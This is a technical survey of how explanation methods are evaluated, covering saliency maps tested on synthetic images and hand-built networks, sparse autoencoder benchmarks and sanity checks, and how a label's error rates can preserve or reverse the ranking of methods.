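*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) objects to the pointing game and other tests that score a saliency map against the region a person would expect. Its example is a network trained to recognise baseball bats, which might instead detect a hitter and a glove and infer the bat from them. Scoring the map against the bat would then count a faithful map as wrong, confusing the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) names this difficulty the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*.

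Kim and colleagues try to remove the doubt about the model by training networks on a known rule. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter, a large box 10 pixels wide and a small box 4 pixels wide. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which gives 12 groups of images. They choose a rule that assigns a label to each group, then train a small convolutional network on thousands of labelled images.

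To check that the network had learned the rule, Kim and colleagues tested it on unseen images from every group. Some groups differ by a single object, so comparing them shows whether that object affects the network's answer. Accuracy was 100 per cent in every group for the simple rules and at least 90 per cent for the complex ones. The test images had the same combinations of objects as the training images.

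One of the simple rules labels an image 1 if it contains a large box and 0 otherwise. In any image with a large box, the map should highlight that box but not the letter or the small box.

One of the complex rules depends first on the small box. If it is present, the label is 1 when the large box is also present and 0 when it isn't. If the small box is missing, the label is 0 for the letter A and 1 for B. The last column of the table shows the results a deletion test would give if the network followed this rule perfectly.

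| Objects in the image | Label | SMERF's right answer | Objects whose removal alone changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, small box | 0 | Small box | Small box |
| A, small box | 0 | Small box | None |
| A, both boxes | 1 | Both boxes | Either box |
| B, both boxes | 1 | Both boxes | Large box |

The deletion test gives a different answer from the planted one in two of the four rows. Removing the small box from the image in the last row leaves the label at 1, because the letter B then determines the label. Even someone who knows the exact rule still has to choose what counts as using an object.

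A network could also produce the same labels by checking the letter first. For A, it would answer 1 only if both boxes are present, and for B, it would answer 0 only if the small box appears without the large one. With no letter, it would follow the large box. This gives the right label in all ten groups that the complex rule covers. SMERF's check establishes only which answers the network gives, so it can't distinguish this rule from the intended one. That leaves some doubt about how the network reaches its answers, because a network that worked this way would use the letter in every image that has one.

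### Ten methods and seven rules

Kim and colleagues tested ten saliency methods on two rules that depend on a single object and five in which several objects interact. From each map, they kept as many of the brightest pixels as the right answer contains and computed the IoU between the two, with 0.5 as the threshold for success. Most methods averaged above 0.5 on the single-object rules, but none did when several objects interacted. The results are from 2022 and the methods were already several years old then, though researchers still use many of them.

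The methods did slightly better on a second measure, the share of the map's total brightness that falls on the relevant objects. On the complex rules, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT (which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input) averaged just over 0.5, but they still failed in many individual groups. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so a user could not have worked out from its maps which rule a network had learned.

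Some of the drop in IoU may come from the size of the objects. The small box is part of the right answer in some groups under all five complex rules, but never under the simple ones. Suppose a map has exactly the right shape but is one pixel too far right and one too low. On the large box, it covers 81 of 100 pixels and has an IoU of 0.68. On the small box, it covers 9 of 16 and has an IoU of 0.39, which counts as a failure. IoU can also be too high, since a map that should highlight both boxes can miss the small one completely and still score 0.76.

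The worst failures came under another complex rule, and size does not explain them. Under this rule, an image with the letter B and the large box should produce a map that highlights only the box. Removing the box changes the label and removing the letter doesn't, so a deletion test agrees with the planted answer. Yet 13 of the 15 versions of the methods had their lowest share of brightness on these images, and most of them highlighted the letter more than the box.

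### Shapes on uninformative backgrounds

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more recent dataset that replaces the black background with busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, are placed on these scenes. The six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, so a network can't use the background to predict the class. All four networks trained on the dataset reached about 99 per cent accuracy on test images with new backgrounds.

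They used the planted shapes mainly to judge evaluation metrics. They made maps with ten methods, measured how closely each map matched the shape, and checked which metrics, computed without the shape, agreed with those measurements. Average Drop, a popular metric, had the lowest correlation. It multiplies the image by the map and measures the proportional drop in class probability. A map that is equally bright everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score.

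Their own metric, ARCC, had the highest correlation. It combines three scores:

$$\mathrm{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{complexity}}\right)^{-1}$$

ROAD compares the effects of removing the most and the least important pixels. Coherency is high if the method produces a similar map when the image is masked with the original map, and complexity is the share of the image that the map covers. In one example, Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, making it much more uniform. ROAD stayed at 0.71 because it depends only on how the pixels are ranked, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

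ARCC's advantage over ROAD may depend on the dataset. Many of the planted shapes are very small, which favors ARCC because it scores compact maps higher. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds, the two metrics performed about equally well.

The planted shape is also an imperfect guide to what the networks use. An accuracy of 99 per cent shows that they depend on the shape, but they might recognise a triangle by its corners alone. Domeniconi and colleagues count any attribution to the background as an error because the background can't help with classification. But it can still influence the network. If a round face in the crowd raises the score for "circle", a faithful map of that score would include the face.

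### Measuring the model's own attributions

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid assuming that the network has learned the planted rule. They remove one part of the input at a time and record the change in the network's output:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for input $x$, and $x \setminus S_j$ is the same input without part $S_j$. The resulting $g_j$ is the importance an explanation should assign to the part. Deleting a part from a real photograph adds noise, but software can redraw a synthetic bird without its wing. The original FunnyBirds procedure also includes birds with missing parts in the training data.

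They applied this to black-and-white bird silhouettes, time series made from the silhouettes' outlines, and tables of three numbers. The table shows the average similarity between each method's attributions and the measured ones, where 1 is a perfect match. RISE and KernelSHAP hide parts of the input and observe the output.

| Data | Model's F1 score | Highest similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
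| Silhouettes | 0.89 | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, 0.380 | LIME, 0.293 |
| Time series | 0.63 | RISE, 0.522 | KernelSHAP, 0.007 |
| Tables | 0.98 | Gradient, 0.980 | LIME, 0.560 |

The time-series model was often wrong, but that doesn't invalidate the test, because the measured importances describe how the model behaves, whether or not its answers are correct.

The gradient's near-perfect result on tables is unsurprising, because the reference is computed in almost the same way. The reference comes from lowering a number by one hundredth of its range and recording the change in output, and a gradient measures the effect of a very small change. On silhouettes, the ranking depends on the measure. LIME came last on similarity but first on how well a map separates relevant from irrelevant places, where it scored 0.932 and the gradient scored 0.500, which is chance.

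Removing one part at a time also has a general weakness, which Zhou and colleagues described earlier. If a classifier accepts either a duck's bill or its feet, both parts get an importance of zero, because removing one still leaves the other.

### Networks built by hand

Another way to know what a network uses is to set its weights by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, justify this by the Rashomon effect, in which many equally accurate models use different information. A planted answer that is correct for one trained network may therefore be wrong for another trained on the same data. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, argue that choosing the weights is also easier than designing a training set that forces a network to use the intended evidence, which may not be possible at all.

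The image network in *AttributionLab* shows how this works. Its task is to say which of several colours covers the most pixels. To detect a colour with red, green and blue values $R$, $G$ and $B$, it computes for each pixel

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\right)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each $I$ is a small group of units that outputs 1 if the pixel has exactly the right value and 0 otherwise, so $C$ is 1 only when all three match. Later layers add up the matches for each colour. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and every pixel of a target colour counts equally. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the coloured patches correctly but gave positive values to some pixels and negative values to neighbouring ones of similar colour. For a trained network, someone could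 defend such a pattern as a real quirk of the model. Here it is an error.

Each test in *XAI-Units* checks one kind of behaviour, like a unit test in software. Seven of its data generators produce tables of numbers, and each comes with a hand-built network. All seven methods tested did well when the network simply added up weighted features, with average errors of at most 0.005, but did much worse when one feature could cancel the effect of another. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The next table gives the mean squared error on cancelling features (lower is better).

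| Method | Hand-built network | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Input × gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Shapley value sampling, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others, clearly did best on the hand-built network. On the trained networks, it did about as well as DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Lee and colleagues suggest that cancellation in the hand-built network drives the gradients to zero, so gradient methods give neither feature any credit. They suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units. If so, the hand-built network exaggerates a weakness that matters less in practice. But the trained networks did not fit the data perfectly, so the planted answer is only approximately correct for them.

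Another test revealed that Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods, applied a normalisation step in DeepLIFT at the wrong point. On a hand-built network with irrelevant features, this fault produced an average error of 62.9, which fell to zero with the correct setting. On trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a benchmark that used only trained networks would probably have missed the fault.

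The image networks in *XAI-Units* are trained, so a low score could again be due to either the network or the attribution method. When the background contained no information about the class, three methods placed 94 to 96 per cent of their attribution on the planted shape for a convolutional network, but only 68 to 71 per cent for a vision transformer. The transformer may use the background more, or the methods may explain it less accurately.

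### From planted data to real models

Kim and colleagues made SMERF's images more realistic by replacing the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, keeping the letter and boxes the same. Scores fell, and every method scored far below the threshold for success on its worst group of images, even under the simple rules. The complex rules were still harder than the simple ones, so the main finding held. They therefore suggest treating a score on plain synthetic images as a rough upper limit on what to expect in realistic settings.

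Before their study of saliency metrics, Tomsett and colleagues tried to obtain right answers by generating images from rules, in the style of tests of human visual reasoning. This restricted them to very simple models, and the results did not indicate what they later found with more complex models and datasets. They mention this only in a footnote and give no figures, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't show how badly synthetic results transfer.

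Whether a result on synthetic images transfers to a real task probably depends on what produces it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which builds synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, predicts that a finding will transfer when the real task shares the mechanism behind it. For example, results that arise because several conditions must hold at once should transfer to document checking, where a valid document also has to meet many conditions. By this reasoning, the failure of gradient methods on cancelling features should transfer to networks that cancel features within a few units, but perhaps not to those that spread the cancellation across many. But users of an explanation method rarely know which mechanism their network contains.

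A failure on planted data can still be informative without resembling a real case. Zhang and colleagues express the claim that a method $A$ works for a whole class of models $\mathcal{F}$ as

$$M(A(f,D),\, f,\, D) \geq \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}$$

where $D$ is the data, $M$ measures faithfulness and $\gamma$ is the required level. A single network on which the method falls below $\gamma$ refutes the claim. This holds only if the planted answer really describes that network, the network belongs to the class and the software implements the method correctly. The Captum fault would otherwise have counted against DeepLIFT itself.

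No number of successes can prove that a method is always faithful, because it may fail on the next network. Brandt and colleagues built an image network by hand and found that guided backpropagation identified the pixels supporting the right class with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.76, which they consider good. But on VGG16, a trained network, the method's maps barely change with the class.

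## Sparse autoencoders scored with probes, machine-written labels and synthetic features

With language models, researchers don't even know which parts to label. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer represents every token as a vector of activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that many of these studies use, the vector has 2,304 numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to one recognisable concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents far more concepts than the vector has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, called a feature. A token's vector is then the sum of the few features relevant to it.

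### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the features from the activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

In the basic design, training minimises

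$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction. A latent fires when its value is above zero. An autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B may have 65,000 latents, with 20 to 200 firing on a typical token.

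Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the largest $k$ latents for each token, BatchTopK applies that limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders also train the first part of the latents to reconstruct the activations without the rest, which encourages those latents to represent general concepts.

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check these designs' latents against. Training rewards the model only for predicting text, and nobody chooses or records how it represents concepts. Many papers therefore compare how well autoencoders reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. But *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and give no insight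 into the model. Sparsity can also distort features. A latent for words starting with S may fire on 95 per cent of them and miss the rest, because more specific latents have absorbed those words.

### Scores that stand in for the true features

Karvonen and colleagues assembled eight scores into what has become the standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Several rely on texts that already have labels, such as biographies labelled with the person's profession and gender.

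Sparse probing tests whether a few latents can identify a labelled attribute. It picks the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the attribute, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on one to five of them. The original version uses five datasets, and a later version called sae-probes uses 113.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. For example, every doctor in its training biographies might be a man and everyone else a woman, so the probe can detect doctors by gender. Researchers set the $N$ latents most associated with gender to zero and test the probe on balanced biographies. The score is the resulting gain in accuracy as a fraction of the original gap between this probe and one trained on unbiased data.

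Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of four professions, then zeroes the $N$ latents that most affect one probe. The score is that probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other three.

SCR and TPP intervene on latents, but they measure the effect on a probe, which may use information that the language model never uses. RAVEL comes closer to a reference measurement because its interventions change the model's own output. It copies selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then checks whether the model's output now puts Paris in Japan and whether it still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success on the two tests.

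Automated interpretation needs no existing labels. A language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a short description, such as "legal terms". A language model then uses the description to predict which new texts make the latent fire, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

### Repeated runs and training

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these scores with three tests. The first test computed each score five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, so any variation was noise. The table's last column gives the smallest difference between two autoencoders that a single run of each can reliably detect, which is about 3.93 times the standard deviation.

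| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as % of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2 | 0.086 |
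| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23 | 0.083 |

TPP and SCR with 500 latents have almost the same standard deviation. It is 23 per cent of the mean for TPP and 6.2 per cent for SCR, mostly because TPP's mean is much lower. TPP is still hard to use at this setting, because a single run could distinguish two autoencoders only if their scores differed by nearly as much as the average score.

The second test followed four autoencoders, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, through training on 1.5 billion tokens. SCR and TPP both fell during training when measured with 50 or more latents. At its standard setting of 10 latents, SCR fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

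Chanin concludes that a score that falls during training must reflect something other than quality. This assumes that training improves the quality the score is meant to measure. Reconstruction did improve, but training for sparsity also encourages the kind of absorption that breaks up the latent for S, so some aspects of quality could actually get worse. The falling scores are a serious reason to doubt SCR and TPP, but would not be enough on their own to reject them.

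Researchers usually compare small variations of one design, which are harder to tell apart. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL and sae-probes with one and five latents. For SCR and TPP with 10 latents, each training seed produced a different winner, so training each variant only once would have given an essentially random result. The rankings from different scores were also nearly unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different autoencoders.

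### Activations built from 16,384 known features

For the third test, which checks validity rather than reliability, Chanin used planted ground truth, as in the synthetic images, but with artificial activations instead of pictures. They come from a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built from 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions. The program creates each activation in four steps:

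1. It decides which features fire by drawing a random number for each and comparing it with a threshold. The most common features have a firing probability of 0.4 and the rarest 0.0005. The random numbers are correlated, so some features tend to fire together.
2. It draws a strength $c_i$ for each firing feature.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees. A feature can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of each parent can fire.
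4. It adds up the directions $d_i$ of the firing features, multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant vector $b$:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i\, d_i + b$$

About 34 features are active in a typical sum. The autoencoder trains only on the sums, not the directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving it 4,096 latents, because real autoencoders probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

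One measure of recovery, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs latents with true features so that the total similarity is as high as possible. With $L$ latents, $N$ features and latent directions $w_j$ of length 1, it is

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)}\lvert w_j^{\top} d_i\rvert$$

where the sum runs over the pairs. Another measure, F1, treats each latent as a detector for its most similar feature and combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). A third, uniqueness, checks whether several latents have the same closest feature.

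No design came close to perfect recovery. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best F1, about 0.88, while probes trained with the right answers averaged 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also confirm that reconstruction is a poor guide to feature recovery. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered features poorly, while Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features best despite poor reconstruction.

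### Do the scores track true recovery?

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these activations, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He rebuilt the tasks for probing, SCR and TPP with synthetic features in place of professions and genders. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true recovery across the 35 autoencoders. In the table, a combination is a task such as detecting whether features 17 and 1,098 fire together.

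| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for combinations, 1 latent | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Probing for combinations, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Probing for single features, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 100 latents | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

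Probing performs best, but its scores reach a ceiling. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder identified single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP with 10 latents did not correlate with MCC on the features the autoencoders should have learned. The correlation reached 0.42 on features that were probably too rare for them to have learned, where there should be none.

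SCR with 10 latents correlates with recovery about as well as probing does, so the table alone gives no reason to drop it. The reason to drop it comes from a perfect autoencoder that Chanin built from the true directions and their exact firings, which scored lower on SCR with 10 latents than 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation with recovery at this setting also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across three variations of the synthetic data, but each variation had only five trained autoencoders, too few for a stable figure.

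Even when the true features are known, it isn't clear how to measure an autoencoder's quality. F1 penalises a latent that fires too often and MCC hardly does, so the two can rank autoencoders differently. Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either one. TPP with 500 latents passes by that rule, even though it tends to give lower scores to autoencoders with higher F1.

### How machine-written labels compare with human ones

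Synthetic features can't be used to test automated interpretation, because they have no meaning that a language model could put into words. Researchers have instead compared machines with people, and how closely the two agree depends on the task.

Agreement between people and language models is high for predicting when a latent fires. For *C²R* (2026), three people described 30 latents and predicted when they would fire, as GPT-5-mini had done, and the model's predictions matched theirs 97.3 per cent of the time. The scores for individual latents correlated less closely, at 0.74. Each person made only 15 predictions per latent, so a single disagreement could move a score by almost 7 percentage points.

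Agreement is lower when people judge what a feature is about or whether it is valid. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model accepted 286 of 723 candidate features and a panel of three psychologists accepted 138. The model accepted 103 of those 138, but the psychologists rejected almost two thirds of the model's choices. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), annotators changed 11 per cent of GPT-4's "semantic" labels.

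High agreement can also mean little when most answers are "no". *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) had a language model classify 300 feature descriptions from Gemma-2-2B as related to alignment or not, and the model matched a human annotator on 84.7 per cent. Always answering "no" would have matched on 83 per cent. When classifying features as related to writing style or not, the model matched on 90 per cent, a clear improvement over the 69 per cent from always answering "no".

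A label that people find convincing may still be wrong about the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) had a language model write new texts to match a feature. People judged that 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate the feature were indistinguishable from its known examples, close to the 83 per cent for texts that did activate it. People and the language model agreed about the concept, but the feature did not fire on it reliably. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a system's pass-or-fail scores agreed with two researchers on 38 and 37 of 40 features, but the researchers were rating plausibility, so their agreement is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

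Machine labels seem more dependable for comparing methods than for confirming that a single description is correct. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) paid crowd workers $720 to check five methods' descriptions of neurons in vision models. The human scores were lower than the automatic ones, but the methods ranked in the same order.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Another way to test the scores is to compute them on a model in which there is little to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the parameters with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations.

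Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per autoencoder with fuzzing, a version of automated interpretation. Fuzzing marks tokens in a text, and a language model decides from a description of the latent whether it fired on the marked tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the results for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, they gave each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell close to chance.

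The control suggests that a language model can easily describe latents from a random network because the network gives the same token the same starting vector every time. The activations therefore still show which token is present, and the autoencoder can learn a latent that fires on one word, such as "papers". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens and found that latents from random networks mostly fired on one or a few. Only the trained network also had latents that fired on many tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

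Some of the descriptions were poor even for simple latents. One latent from a random network fired on "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but the language model described it as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

Researchers replying in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* also blamed single-token latents. One blamed the evaluation methods rather than the autoencoders, and was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse. The thread quotes a 2023 Anthropic study that tried the same control on a one-layer model. The study found many single-token features, but the others were hard to interpret. Heap and colleagues don't dispute that trained networks have richer features. They argue that an average score doesn't reveal the difference, and their measure of token spread supports both sides.

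### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They began with synthetic activations made from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, and gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and the right sparsity.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, though they explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common.

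The 7 to 9 per cent figure weights every feature equally. The most common 8 per cent of features account for just over half of all firings, based on the frequencies used to generate the data. An autoencoder that learns only those features misses most of the dictionary but can still represent a good part of what happens on a typical token.

Rankings on synthetic data also depend on the set-up. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka recovered features worst, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it best of the five designs they tested. The two studies used different training settings and different measures of recovery.

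On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random baselines. The first freezes the decoder directions at random values. The second lets each direction move only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more. The third freezes the encoder's weights at random values and trains the firing thresholds and the decoder. The best baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. The next table gives the other results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B.

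| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder nearly frozen | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, 1 latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, 5 latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline does well on everything. Across two language models and two designs, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

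The baselines are also only partly random. Two of the three have a fully trained encoder, which alone determines when a latent fires, and probing and automated interpretation measure only firing. With the encoder frozen, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation. The nearly frozen decoder can also move towards true features. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to that start. Raising the minimum similarity to the start to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, but the editing score then fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, so the decoder's movement explains only part of the result.

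Chanin tested a fully random autoencoder tuned to the same sparsity as a trained one, and a second autoencoder with only its decoder directions shuffled among the latents.

| Score | Trained | Directions shuffled | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
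| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

All six scores were lower for the fully random autoencoder, so they respond to something that training provides. Shuffling gave every latent the wrong direction, but it didn't change the scores from automated interpretation or either kind of probing. These scores don't use a latent's direction, so they can't show what it contributes to the language model. They are also high enough for a random autoencoder that someone might mistake it for a weak but genuine one.

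### Invalid scores, or scores for a weaker claim?

These results could mean that the scores are invalid, or that they are valid for a weaker claim than recovery of the model's features. The second reading fits automated interpretation and probing. If a latent in a random network fires on "papers", a description that lets someone predict this is accurate. Similarly, a high probing score shows that some latent correlates with a labelled attribute, though Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will do so by chance. Neither an accurate description nor a high probing score shows that the language model uses the latent.

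RAVEL supports a claim about control over the model's behavior. An autoencoder with a nearly frozen decoder is useful for editing if it can change where the model places Paris without changing the language the model associates with the city, whether or not its directions match true features.

SCR and TPP are harder to defend this way. Even as measures of how neatly a few latents separate labelled attributes, they should give a perfect set of features a high score and produce the same winner across repeated training runs. SCR failed both tests at its standard setting, and TPP failed the second.

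Many people who use autoencoders need more than the weaker claims. Korznikov and colleagues note that researchers label individual latents, adjust them and draw conclusions about the model from each one, which makes sense only if single latents correspond to something in the model. They call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend training the three partly random baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap between the design and the baselines on each score.

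They suggest that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple set-up, because partly random versions of TopK also scored well on real activations. But if these scores can't certify that an autoencoder has found true features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them, which is hard to judge without a better reference.

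## When a cheap label keeps the ranking of methods, and how to check

Someone choosing between two explanation methods mainly needs to know which is better. A cheap label can be wrong often and still rank the methods correctly, provided it is wrong equally often for both. A simple model from medical testing shows when this works.

### Error rates and expected scores

Suppose each explanation is either faithful or unfaithful, and either passes or fails the label's test, as with hits and misses in the pointing game. Faithfulness comes in degrees, but two categories keep the arithmetic simple. The label's hit rate, $se$ (for sensitivity), is the share of faithful explanations that pass. Its correct rejection rate, $sp$ (for specificity), is the share of unfaithful explanations that fail.

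If a share $T$ of a method's explanations are faithful, its passes come from two sources: faithful explanations that the label recognises and unfaithful ones that it lets through. The expected score is

$$se \cdot T + (1-sp)(1-T) = (1-sp) + (se+sp-1)\,T$$

If $se$ and $sp$ are the same for every method, the expected score rises linearly with $T$ whenever $se + sp$ exceeds 1, so the methods keep their true order. If the sum is 1, every method gets the same expected score. If it is below 1, the order reverses. This reversal can happen with the classifier that detects trains by their rails, because the box fails every faithful map and passes some unfaithful ones.

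If method A has $T = 0.70$ and method B has $T = 0.60$, with $se = 0.9$ and $sp = 0.8$ for both, then A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.62. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7, so a benchmark needs about twice as many images to detect it.

The factor $se + sp - 1$ is called Youden's J. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive the same relationship for language models that judge other models' answers, and recommend choosing judges by J instead of ordinary accuracy. In one example, 8.3 per cent of the answers broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76 per cent of the violations and cleared 85 per cent of the acceptable answers, while another caught 57 per cent and cleared 92 per cent. The second judge was more accurate because most answers were acceptable, but the first had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49) and would preserve more of the difference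 between models.

They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Selecting by J found the judge that ranked models best 75.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.5 per cent when selecting by accuracy. However, the simulation assumed that each judge had the same error rates for every model, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice.

### How unequal errors reverse the order

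Now suppose that $se$ falls to 0.7 for method A alone, because 22 per cent of its faithful maps highlight only context outside the box, such as rails. A's score drops to 0.55, below B's 0.62, although A's explanations are more often faithful. With 10,000 images per method, this gap would be about ten standard errors, so the wrong ranking would look conclusive.

When only $se$ differs, the gap between the scores is

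$$(se_B+sp-1)(T_A-T_B) - (se_B-se_A)\,T_A$$

The first term, 0.07 in this example, is A's real advantage after shrinking. The second, 0.14, is the penalty for the label's extra errors on A. A would lose its lead if its hit rate fell below 0.8, so a 10-point difference in error rates can cancel a 10-point difference in faithfulness.

B's errors may differ too. If B tends to outline the most prominent object regardless of what the classifier uses, many of its unfaithful maps will pass. With $sp = 0.5$ for B, its score rises to 0.74, which is higher than A's score was even before A's hit rate fell.

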